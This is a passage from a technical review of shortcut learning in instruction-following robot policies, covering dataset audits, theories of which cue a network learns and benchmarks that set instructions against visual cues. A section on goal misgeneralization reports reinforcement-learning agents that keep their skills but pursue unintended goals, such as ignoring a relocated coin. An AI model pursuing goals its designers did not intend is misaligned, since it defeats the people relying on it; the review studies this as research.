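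The result of an audit also depends on which images it includes. Once the arm is reaching for a drawer, the image reveals the task even in LIBERO-Goal. If the first 10 frames of a 100-frame episode fit two tasks equally well and the other 90 fit only one, the average uncertainty is 0.1 bits, even though the robot cannot choose correctly without the instruction. Xu and colleagues argue from the majority of frames, and by that standard a well-designed dataset can look poor. The first frame better shows whether the robot needs the instruction to choose its task. The average still matters for training, because when it is low, the network can fit most of the examples with little use of the instruction.

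### Datasets assembled from separate collections

Large robot datasets usually combine smaller ones, and this alone can produce a spurious correlation. Xing and colleagues analyse two sub-datasets of equal size, with a relevant factor u (here the instruction) and an irrelevant factor v (here the camera angle). They assume that u and v are independent within each sub-dataset and that the two sub-datasets share no instructions or camera angles.

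Under these assumptions, the angle reveals which sub-dataset an episode belongs to, which is 1 bit, and nothing further about the instruction. So I(u; v) = 1. The entropy of the instruction is that same bit plus the average entropy within the sub-datasets:

H(u) = 1 + ½[H(u₁) + H(u₂)].

The same holds for v. Xing and colleagues then divide the mutual information by the average of the two entropies, which gives a score between 0 and 1. If C is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets, then H(u) + H(v) = 2 + C/2, and

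normalized mutual information = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4).

Xing and colleagues conclude that low diversity within the sub-datasets strengthens the spurious correlation. This is true of the normalized score, but the mutual information is always 1 bit. The normalized score changes with how much else varies, and for the instruction it matters which factor varies. The next table assumes that all options are equally common.

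| In each sub-dataset | C | Normalized score | Uncertainty about the instruction, given the angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 instruction, 1 angle | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 2 instructions, 2 angles | 4 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 4 instructions, 4 angles | 8 | 0.33 | 2 bits |
| 1 instruction, 16 angles | 8 | 0.33 | 0 bits |

The last two rows have the same score, but in the last row the angle still determines the instruction completely. An audit should therefore report the conditional entropy alongside the normalized score. More varied angles reduced shortcuts when Xing and colleagues trained policies. The angle remained a sufficient cue, so the explanation must involve what networks learn easily.

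Overlap between the sub-datasets weakens the correlation. Let K be the total probability of the shared values, added up over both factors and both sub-datasets, so that it runs from 0 (nothing shared) to 4 (everything shared). Xing and colleagues derive the bound

normalized mutual information ≤ (4 − K) / (C + 4 − K).

Suppose each camera recorded its own bag in half of its episodes and a third bag, shared by both cameras, in the other half. Then C = 2 and K = 1, and the bound is 0.6. The exact value is 0.4, compared with 0.67 for the same C without overlap. The policy now needs the instruction to determine when to take the third bag. When the instruction names one of the other two bags, the policy could still use the camera to choose between them, so the overlap makes the shortcut less useful but doesn't rule it out.

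The proof of this bound has a gap, because it works only if each shared value is equally common in both sub-datasets. Suppose one sub-dataset has 95% tissue-bag instructions and 95% left-camera images, the other has 5% of each, and the two factors are independent within both. Every value is shared, so K = 4 and the bound is zero, but the true score is about 0.55.

Unequal counts of this kind occur in practice. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that pulls books from a shelf. When another book lies on top of the target, the robot has to pull vertically, because pulling horizontally makes the stacked book fall. The demonstrations included vertical pulling against both white and dark backgrounds, but their numbers were so uneven that a white background was correlated with horizontal pulling. Checking only whether both backgrounds appeared with the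 right action would not have revealed this correlation.

### What the Open X-Embodiment data look like

Xing and colleagues measured the diversity of 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment that developers had selected for quality and used to train several well-known policies. They used two pretrained vision networks to convert the first image of each episode into a list of numbers, and a third network to do the same for the instructions. They scored diversity as 1 divided by the average similarity of two randomly chosen episodes, where the similarity of two items at distance r is e^(−tr²).

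Every sub-dataset scored far lower on diversity than ten image and image–text collections such as ImageNet and COCO. DROID, a newer robot dataset designed to be more varied, was still several orders of magnitude less diverse. The score is exponential, so these ratios make the gaps sound more extreme than they are, and the ranking is more informative. At the setting used for the comparison, t = 20, adding 0.35 to every squared distance, on a scale from 0 to 4, multiplies the diversity by about 1,100.

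The sub-datasets also overlapped very little. In a two-dimensional map of the image features, they formed separate clusters, while the ordinary image collections were mixed together. Of 182,158 distinct instructions, only 165 occurred in more than one sub-dataset, and only 3.7% of the pairs of sub-datasets shared any instructions. Most sub-datasets had fewer than ten instructions.

These counts compare exact wordings, so they overstate how different the tasks are. The features of instructions from different sub-datasets were closer together than those of texts from different image–text collections, because many instructions describe the same skills, such as picking up an object and placing it somewhere. The images were much further apart than the instructions. Xing and colleagues suspect that this makes visual cues easier to learn than the words.

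Low diversity and little overlap correspond to small values of C and K, for which the formulas give the strongest correlations. But similarity scores are not entropies, and Xing and colleagues did not calculate C or K for Open X-Embodiment. Their measurements make it likely that a picture of the scene narrows down the instruction considerably, but do not give the reduction in bits.

### What an audit can miss

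An audit based on a list of factors finds only the cues that somebody thought to include. Von Osten would not have listed his head movements, because he did not know that his horse was responding to them. A classifier that uses the whole image partly avoids this problem, but a good score shows only that something in the image predicts the instruction. Xing and colleagues say that their analysis does not identify the specific correlations that policies exploit in Open X-Embodiment.

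Their formulas also assume that factors are independent within each sub-dataset, but they found exceptions. In one collection from Berkeley, people's activity changed the background over time, and these changes coincided with changes of task. In another, from Carnegie Mellon, the scene and the task changed together. Each of these collections is several smaller datasets, and an auditor who treated it as one uniform source would miss the correlation between them. A third collection, Language Table, also falls into clusters, but only because the lighting changed occasionally. Those clusters create no shortcut because the tasks did not change with the lighting.

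A decision that never varies is harder to notice. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerturBot* that in successful demonstrations a robot always lifts its arm after closing the gripper. Nothing in these demonstrations teaches a policy to check whether it is holding anything. Mutual information does not reveal this, because a decision with zero entropy has zero mutual information with every cue. When Liu and colleagues trained π0.5, a successor to π0, on ordinary demonstrations, it failed 82% of 50 trials that tested for this error. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, since they would all contain the same lift. An auditor should therefore also list the decisions that are the same in every episode and consider whether they should be.

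A network does not necessarily use a correlation that the audit finds. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a different object in a familiar scene, OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA followed the scene rather than the instruction, as SmolVLA did, but π0 and related models did not.

Networks can also rely more on one cue than on another that is equally predictive. Qi and colleagues trained six policies on data in which each colour always went with one type of object, for example blue with stars and red with cups. They then asked for a blue cup when only a blue star and a red cup were on the table. Across such tests, all six policies followed the colour more often than the object type, although an audit would have shown the two to be equally predictive.

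## Predicting which cue a network will learn

Qi and colleagues' six policies all favoured colour over an equally predictive feature, so something besides predictiveness and chance must influence which cue a network learns. Researchers have studied this mostly in small agents that receive a reward but no instruction, because with such agents they can control every feature and train hundreds of them.

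### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, provided the first experimental demonstrations of what they call goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. One experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The researchers trained the agent on a version of the game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

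The agent's behaviour in training fit both "move right" and "go to the end wall". To separate them, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. The agent also contained a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses the moves. The critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference, so the two parts had learned different cues from the same episodes.

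Goal misgeneralization became much less common when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn an unintended goal when it relies on simpler features or brings more frequent feedback than the intended one. In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so almost every key was useful. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

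The training objective also affects how much rare exceptions count. Most agents learn to maximise their average reward, and an agent that ignores the coin loses little on average if the coin is out of place in only a few levels. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. An agent trained to minimise its worst expected regret can't offset failures in those levels with successes elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that goal misgeneralization is possible when an agent approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises worst expected regret. In its experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the policy that the theory describes.

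### Colour, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, which suggests that it had learned the colour of its goal rather than the shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that shrinking the game's images before passing them to the agent made the line invisible about half of the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. They built a simpler maze without this difference, trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes. In the first experiment, 100 agents differed only in the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the training mazes. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several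 had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line while others still chose the gem. Most agents remained competent at finding objects, so loss of skill does not explain why their preferences differed.

The likely explanation lies in how a network receives a colour image, as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in the red and green grids. Against a black background, a red line doesn't show up in the green grid, so an agent that finds its goal through that grid can detect only the yellow gem. In a version of the maze with black backgrounds, agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape therefore came from which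 grid the agent happened to rely on, and this could change when the researchers retrained it with another seed.

Some seeds produced very unusual agents. For example, of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A prediction about the average network may therefore not hold for the particular network a developer deploys.

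### Predicting preferences from training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. Their agents searched 8×8 mazes for a goal object with a fixed colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring), which makes 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of each agent on every red or black goal. The main analysis covers the resulting 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor object at least part of the time, for a total of 298.

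For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent ran through 100 mazes for each pair. Training had not determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, so its choices might have been erratic. To check, the researchers gave each object a score, much like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent chooses one object over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. The agent preferred the higher-scoring object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This shows that each agent's choices were consistent with one another, but not that they could be predicted from its training.

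On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, but an agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red objects. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Values learned in the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and the new feature less than it would have without the first stage.

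The result for shape seems to conflict with the yellow gem experiment, in which the network learned colour rather than shape. Together, the results suggest that neither cue is generally stronger. Which one a network learns depends on the particular colours and shapes and on how the image presents them.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's prediction method, latent policy gradients, replaces each agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training changes them.

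1. Describe each object by a list φ with ten entries, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and zeros elsewhere.
2. Represent what the agent has learned by ten numbers, w. The value of an object is v = φ · Sw. The matrix S determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another.
3. Assume that the agent reaches its training goal with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ).
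4. Change w in 100 small steps that increase this probability. An additional term, with weight τ, stops the value from growing indefinitely. Each step is (1 − τv) σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ.
5. If there is a second stage, repeat step 4 with the new goal, starting from the current w.
6. To predict a choice between objects a and b, make the probabilities of a, b and neither proportional to eᵛᵃ, eᵛᵇ and 1, where vᵃ and vᵇ are the two objects' values.

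All 298 agents have the same 55 adjustable entries of S, the same weight τ and the same starting value for w. Brown and Young fitted these 57 numbers to the agents' observed choices.

The resemblance to the Rescorla–Wagner rule is clearest when S has only diagonal entries sᵢ. Each feature then contributes Vᵢ = sᵢwᵢ to the value of the object. For every feature of the training goal, a step changes this contribution in proportion to

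sᵢ² (1/τ − ΣVⱼ).

The bracketed term is an error that all the goal's features share, and sᵢ² acts as the feature's salience. The remaining factor is the same for every feature, so it affects the speed of learning but not each feature's share of the value.

The fitted numbers also show how the three patterns arise together. The next table gives each feature's value when training starts from zero and continues until the error disappears. The trained goal reaches a total value of 1.

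| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

In the last row, red already has value when the second stage begins, which leaves less error for "cross" to reduce. "Cross" ends at 0.25, compared with 0.67 when the agent trains only on the red cross. "Diamond" keeps nearly all of its value because the second stage contains no diamonds. The real agent with this history showed the same strengthening of red and the same weak response to crosses.

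The method predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, or 79.0% after leaving out the episodes in which agents reached neither object. These figures come from the agents used to fit the 57 numbers, but the prediction loss was only about 1% higher on held-out agents. Brown and Young also fitted the method to agents with one stage of training and tested it on agents with two, where its loss was 0.19, compared with 0.38 for a uniform guess. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method, so order had little effect overall, although it could matter a lot when two goals shared a feature. The researchers trained each agent with only one seed, so they could not measure how much its preferences would vary between training runs.

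### Gradient starvation

Brown and Young connect the inhibition of new features to gradient starvation, in which a feature that a network learns quickly leaves too little error signal for it to learn others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed a more general theory for cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

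With two categories, let m be the margin by which the network's output favours the right answer. The loss on an example is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the error signal has size 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.5 when m = 0. If the cue alone brings m to 5, the signal falls to about 0.0067, so the example contributes about 75 times less to learning every feature, including the instruction. Unlike the error in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, this signal never reaches zero, so the instruction can still gain influence, but only very slowly.

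Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line could divide the groups, the network used both coordinates. After the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different architecture and several standard ways to limit overfitting did not make it use the vertical coordinate.

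Formally, feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the network's final response to j. This provably happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, under an approximation for very wide networks. In one thought experiment, a chess book marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network could learn to play chess or simply follow the arrows. The book contains everything the network needs to learn chess, but once it can follow the arrows, it has no remaining errors to drive it to learn the game.

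If starvation causes a shortcut, keeping the error signal from fading should weaken it. The researchers tested this by training a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where very few of the blond people were men. With ordinary training, the network classified only 40% of blond men correctly. Adding a penalty that kept its outputs from becoming too confident raised this to 83%. This supports their explanation, although they tuned four settings of the penalty for this task.

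### Availability and predictivity

Starvation explains how an early advantage can last, but not which feature gains it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that affect this. A feature's predictivity is how often it indicates the right answer in the training data. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. An audit of the training data can measure predictivity, but availability depends partly on the network.

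In one experiment, Hermann and colleagues gave networks two noisy features. The first predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the second only 85%, but the second was 64 times as large in the input. Even an ideal classifier would use both, because both carry information, so the researchers measured how much more a network relied on the second feature than the ideal classifier did. The networks relied on it too much, and the excess grew with the number of layers.

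The same happened in images when the less reliable feature was the colour of a large object and the more reliable one was the colour of a small object. The researchers also trained networks to classify birds in photographs where the background usually matched the type of bird. Removing the background's colour or showing less of it improved accuracy on birds against backgrounds that didn't match their type.

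Under several simplifying assumptions, one theory predicts that a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. Here a is the feature's size in the input, and μ is the distance from each category's average to the midpoint between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. A larger μ means the feature is more predictive. Features that are right 90% and 85% of the time have μ values of about 1.28 and 1.04. The less predictive feature therefore dominates once it is more than about 1.24 times as large as the other, though the rule does not give the size of the difference in sensitivity.

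Hermann and colleagues found little such bias in linear networks. The two features they used sometimes disagreed, and a linear network can then find the best weights whatever the sizes of the inputs. Nonlinear networks remained biased despite the disagreements. In the earlier worked example, the larger cue dominated the linear network only because it always agreed with the instruction.

Changing the camera angle alters nearly every pixel of an image, so the angle should be highly available to a robot policy. The availability of a written instruction is harder to estimate, because the instruction doesn't occupy any pixels.

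Availability is also hard to define. If it means "whatever the network ends up using", it explains nothing, so researchers need to measure it independently. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that earlier work offers several criteria, including whether a simple classifier can read the feature from the untrained network and whether a short program could compute it. The paper avoids choosing between these criteria by using artificial features that depend on whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, with the string's length representing availability.

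*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) derives a measure of availability from the patterns that a network fits most readily. The measure rose when a shortcut was better correlated with the right answer, so it doesn't cleanly separate availability from predictivity. When the data contained two shortcuts, it also failed to detect the one that the network learned later.

### The effects of more data and noisier training

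Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, suggest that the preferred feature depends on the amount of data. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule that takes C bits to describe, and whose imperfect predictions cost D extra bits per example, has a total cost of C + ND for N examples. A complex rule that predicts better therefore replaces a simple one when

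N > (C_complex − C_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex).

Suppose following the instruction takes 1,000 more bits to describe than following the camera angle. If the instruction always identifies the task and the angle does so in 99 of 100 demonstrations, relying on the angle requires about 0.08 extra bits per demonstration. The instruction then becomes the better choice after about 12,500 demonstrations. If the angle always matches the task, relying on it requires no extra bits, so the instruction never becomes the better choice, however much data there is.

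More data can also lead a network to learn a spurious cue. Marty and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits that contained watermarks. The watermarks helped predict the answer, but the network had to memorise many different patterns to use them. The theory predicts that the digit's shape is the better choice with moderate amounts of data, but that with enough data, learning the watermarks becomes worthwhile, even though they may fail in a new environment. The networks' choices changed in the predicted order. The 1,000 bits in the example above is an invented figure, and nobody knows the real one for a robot policy. In the theory, the figure also depends on what the learner already knows, so the figure for using the instruction might be much lower for a network pretrained on language.

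How the training program samples the data also affects which cue a network learns. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* describes a network that first learned the colour of digits and only later came to rely on their shape. Adding random noise to the images increased its reliance on colour, while using fewer examples to compute each weight change reduced it. The paper's theory likewise predicts that training on all examples at once favours the shortcut and that small random batches favour the intended feature. The theory assumes that separate parts of the network already specialise in each feature, which may not hold in large networks.

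### Measuring feature strength

In 2026, researchers proposed measuring a feature's strength directly, without explaining why it wins. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to sort texts into two categories that differed in two ways, such as Spanish code and English prose. They then tested it on Spanish prose and English code to see whether it followed the language or the presence of code. They repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, with each pair matched both ways round, and used the results to give every feature a strength. The difference between two features' strengths predicts which one the model will follow and how firmly.

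When the researchers predicted the result for each pair of features from the results for the other pairs, they identified the winner 92.4% of the time. Language was among the strongest features, while truthfulness and harmfulness were among the weakest. A single strength score per feature does not capture everything, because for some pairs the winner changed when the researchers reversed which values went together in training. When two features had nearly equal strengths, about 40% of training runs produced a model that gave the same answer to almost every text.

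Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made the trained model rely more on it, so an instruction can change which feature a network learns. But that instruction was the same for every text, whereas a robot's instruction changes between episodes and is itself one of the features the network could learn to rely on.

### From small agents to instructed networks

None of these experiments tests predictions on a large network that must follow varying instructions. Brown and Young's agents started from random weights, whereas a VLA starts from a pretrained model. Since early values persisted in the mazes, pretraining might affect which cue a VLA learns. The six VLAs that Gerigk and colleagues trained on the same demonstrations had very different shortcut rates, so no prediction based only on the demonstrations could have been right about all of them.

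The methods also require a list of the competing features and many trained networks. Brown and Young trained 298 small agents to estimate how quickly each feature gains value, but few developers could afford to do this with a VLA. A developer could still use these findings to test the likeliest cues first, which are those that are highly predictive, visible across much of the image, or familiar from earlier training.

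## Testing robot policies by setting the instruction against the cue

A developer who has listed the most likely cues can test whether a trained policy uses them by changing its input and watching what the robot does. In order of increasing strength of evidence, researchers have removed the instruction, corrupted it, replaced it with another task that the same scene allows, and run crossed tests, which set the instruction against a chosen cue. A robot given no instruction, or a meaningless one, has nothing to disobey, so its behaviour shows only what it does by default. When a clear instruction conflicts with a habit, the robot's behaviour shows which of the two it follows. A crossed test also helps to identify the habit, because the tester has chosen the cue.

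### Removing the instruction

Training a policy without instructions shows how much of a benchmark a policy can solve from images alone. Lian and colleagues also trained a policy on images alone for 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark. It succeeded in 44.6% of episodes, compared with 47.8% for a policy trained with instructions. As with most of the LIBERO tasks described earlier, success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a policy follows instructions. But the result doesn't show that the policy trained with instructions ignored them, because the two policies are different networks.

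Their third experiment is harder to interpret. On two large parts of Open X-Embodiment, training without instructions reached a loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 with instructions, which Lian and colleagues regard as comparable. They then tested in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose images look different from the training data. The policy without instructions almost never succeeded, whereas the same type of policy with instructions had an average success rate of 55.2%. Lian and colleagues take the failure as key evidence of a visual shortcut, but that policy had no instructions to use, and the comparison suggests that instructions helped the other policy a lot.

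Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested policies that had been trained with instructions after removing the instructions. Average success across the four parts of LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5 and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0. In LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, no policy succeeded more than 10.2% of the time.

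These scores don't show that π0 follows instructions much better than OpenVLA-OFT. An empty instruction is an unfamiliar input and may disrupt the whole movement, so a low score doesn't show that the policy normally uses the words correctly. A high score is ambiguous too, because a robot that performs the usual task when told nothing might still do something else when asked. Removing the instruction is more useful as a control alongside other tests. The benchmark *ManipScope* (2026), for example, records which object the robot displaces first under each instruction and includes runs with an empty instruction to establish the default.

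### Corrupting the instruction

Policies older than the current VLAs already performed suspiciously well when the words in their instructions were nonsense. Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation*, tested four policies whose instructions mixed words with pictures of objects. When they replaced the words with random characters, one policy's success on the easiest level fell from 82.7% to 50.8%, and all four stayed above chance. However, the pictures were left intact, so the instructions still conveyed part of the task.

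*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with meaningless strings such as "xxx", and the robot made nearly the same movement as before. This result is presented as an example, without a count of trials. In the wider benchmark, the performance of OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, which all score above 90% on LIBERO, nearly collapsed when objects were moved or the task was changed. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) uses a corrected version of the program that loads LIBERO-PRO's tasks, so comparing scores between the two papers requires some care. A successor, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), adds disturbances while the robot is working.

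Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, measured the effect of corruption in four policies. Two were VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The other two, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, were world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. The researchers replaced either the nouns in each instruction or the entire sentence, kept the starting state fixed, and counted an episode as a success if the robot completed the original task. The results for π0.5 were:

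| Part of LIBERO | Demonstrated tasks per scene | Original instruction | Random nouns | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 98.8% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Object | 1 | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% |
| Long | 1 | 92.4% | 94.2% | 78.6% |
| Goal | 10 | 98.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |

The second column explains most of the last one. When the instruction is nonsense, a policy can still identify the task from the image in LIBERO-Object, but in LIBERO-Goal a random choice would be right only 10% of the time. The three policies other than π0.5 scored between 4.0% and 12.0% on LIBERO-Goal with nonsense instructions. π0.5 clearly uses the words in LIBERO-Goal, because it succeeds in 98% of episodes when they are intact.

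The drop from 98.2% to 64.9% in LIBERO-Object needs a different explanation, because the scene identifies the task whether or not the instruction is corrupted. As with an empty instruction, the unfamiliar input may disturb the robot's movement. The size of a drop under corruption is therefore a poor measure of how much the instruction determines which object the robot chooses.

The random-noun results are weaker evidence of a shortcut than they look. Jiang and colleagues replaced only nouns on a list of 45, which omits "soup", "dressing", "ketchup", "milk" and "juice". Five of the ten targets in LIBERO-Object have names made up entirely of words not on the list. In the instruction to put the ketchup in the basket, only "basket" would change, so the robot could still read which object to pick up. "Stove" is also missing, which may have helped π0.5 keep 81.5% in LIBERO-Goal.

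### Requesting a different task in the same scene

The test has a right answer if the instruction asks for a task that the robot could do, other than the one the cue suggests. *InstructMove* (2026), a benchmark of pick-and-place tasks, formally requires that the set G of plausible goals in the scene contain at least two members and that the instruction match exactly one of them, g*. The tester changes the instruction but not the scene, so a policy that relies only on the scene will keep doing what it did before.

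Jiang and colleagues applied this test to LIBERO-Object by changing only the name of the object to pick up. The four policies went for the original target in 86.5–98.3% of simulated trials and for the requested one in 0.5–13.0%. They usually completed the original task, at rates from 69.5% for π0.5 to 95.0% for FastWAM. π0.5 completed it about as often when asked for a different object as when given a random sentence. On real robots, π0.5 went for the original target in 80.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%. A probe could still read the name of the requested object from the network's internal activity, so the wrong choice was not due to the network losing that name.

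The requested objects were visible and within reach, and in the simulated tests each had been a target elsewhere in the training data. The robot was therefore probably able to pick them up, though it may never have practised picking up that object from that place. Fang and colleagues' benchmark, LIBERO-CF, contains 50 new requests for LIBERO scenes. On average, π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of trials and the scene's usual object in 65.6%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 4.7% and 83.6%. To test whether inability explained the failures, the researchers removed the usual object in one group of 15 requests and left the instruction unchanged. Average success across three policies doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%, and π0.5's rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

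The robots could do more of the requested tasks once the competing object was removed, so some of the failures were not due to a missing skill. In the remaining 60%, the robot may still have reached for the empty place or been unable to make the new movement. The test shows that the usual object attracts the robot, but not whether the robot recognises the object itself or its location.

A policy's success also depends on which part of the instruction changes. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) tested π0.5 on 40 original tasks and 59 new ones in the same scenes, with 20 episodes per task. They first checked in simulation that each new task was physically possible. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of episodes on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones.

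| What the new instruction changes | Episodes | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The object to pick up | 760 | 29.3% |
| The place to put it | 260 | 0% |
| The description that picks out one of two similar objects | 100 | 11.0% |
| The action, such as opening a drawer | 60 | 31.7% |

If k equally common, mutually exclusive tasks share a scene, a policy that ignores the instruction can succeed in at most 1/k of episodes. If it always performs the original task, it will score zero on the new ones. So the 29.3% for changed objects means the instruction had some influence, although success ranged from 0% to 80% between tasks. The zero for changed destinations is harder to interpret because Hou and Zhao recorded only success and failure. A robot that took the bowl to its old destination would get the same score as one that set off for the new destination and dropped the bowl on the way.

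### Crossing tasks with a chosen cue

A policy that ignores a new request in an unchanged scene could be responding to the background, the camera angle, the usual object or that object's position, because all of these cues stay the same. A crossed test varies one of them. Xing and colleagues did this with the camera angle and the two bags, and Gerigk and colleagues did it with the camera angle in LIBERO.

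Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, used an object's position as the cue. A simulated robot received an instruction to grasp one of five objects on a table, such as an apple or a mug. During training, each object appeared in only three of five regions. The test placed it in one of the other two, so every object and every region was familiar but the combination was new.

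Emukpere and colleagues used three scores. *Success* means the robot holds the requested object at the end. *Grasp-anything* means it grasped some object at any point. *Reach* means the gripper ends within 5 cm of the requested object. On familiar combinations, SmolVLA succeeded in 44% of 100 episodes and reached the requested object in all 100. On new combinations, it reached the requested object in only 2% of episodes and never succeeded, although it grasped something in 31%.

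A robot that picked one of the five regions at random would have reached the right object about 20% of the time. SmolVLA did much worse, so it was probably going to regions where it had seen the object before. Each object had three familiar regions and the robot always found the right one, so it had not just memorised one position per object. It apparently used the image to choose among the familiar regions, but it did not search the other two.

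### Lost skill or lost obedience

The same researchers also trained SmolVLA with increasingly varied object positions. In the easiest setting, each object stayed within its own small region, and in the hardest, it could be anywhere on a 35 × 50 cm surface. The last column of the table divides success by grasp-anything to show how often an episode with a grasp ended with the right object in the gripper.

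| Placement | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach | Success among episodes with a grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small jitter (4 × 6 cm) | 90% | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| Medium jitter (8 × 12 cm) | 37% | 48% | 93% | 77% |
| Large jitter (12 × 16 cm) | 41% | 50% | 100% | 82% |
| Full randomization | 2% | 12% | 4% | 17% |

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the robot kept its ability to grasp but lost the link between the word and the object. The table supports only part of this. From small to medium jitter, success fell by 53 percentage points, but grasp-anything fell by 50, so most of the loss came from failing to grasp at all. With full randomization, grasp-anything fell to 12%. The robot still made smooth, confident grasping motions, but these are weak evidence that it kept the ability to grasp, since they usually picked up nothing.

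Another experiment helps to separate the two losses. With a single object placed anywhere on the table, SmolVLA had no choice to make, yet it succeeded in only 15% of episodes. Even if it had always chosen the right one of five objects, it would probably not have succeeded much more often than that. Choosing the wrong object can therefore account for roughly 13 of the 88 points lost between small jitter and full randomization. There is some evidence that SmolVLA also failed to choose correctly, since the 17% of grasps that were of the right object is close to the 20% expected by chance, but only 12 episodes included a grasp. The new combinations of object and region are better evidence of this failure, because the jitter there was small and SmolVLA had grasped the same objects in the same regions.

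Reaching the object does not always show that the policy used the camera. In the small-jitter setting, the farthest corner of a region is 3.6 cm from its centre, so a gripper that always went to the centre would count as reaching the object. In the large-jitter setting, the same strategy would reach only about 41% of the objects. SmolVLA reached all of them, so it must have used the camera, at least to correct its aim within a region.

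Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations made little difference in the hardest setting. SmolVLA's success rate went from 2% to 1% and π0.5's from 4% to 6%, changes small enough that they could be chance with 100 test episodes. π0.5's reach rose from 11% to 16%, which might be a real improvement or noise. The researchers had frozen π0.5's image encoder and trained only the part that produces actions, which may partly explain its low scores.

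*RoboFollow* (2026) describes a benchmark that avoids some of this difficulty by keeping the movements easy. It uses simple objects and short tasks, and it scores what the robot tries to do separately from whether it succeeds. Performance still fell sharply after very small changes to the scene or the instruction.

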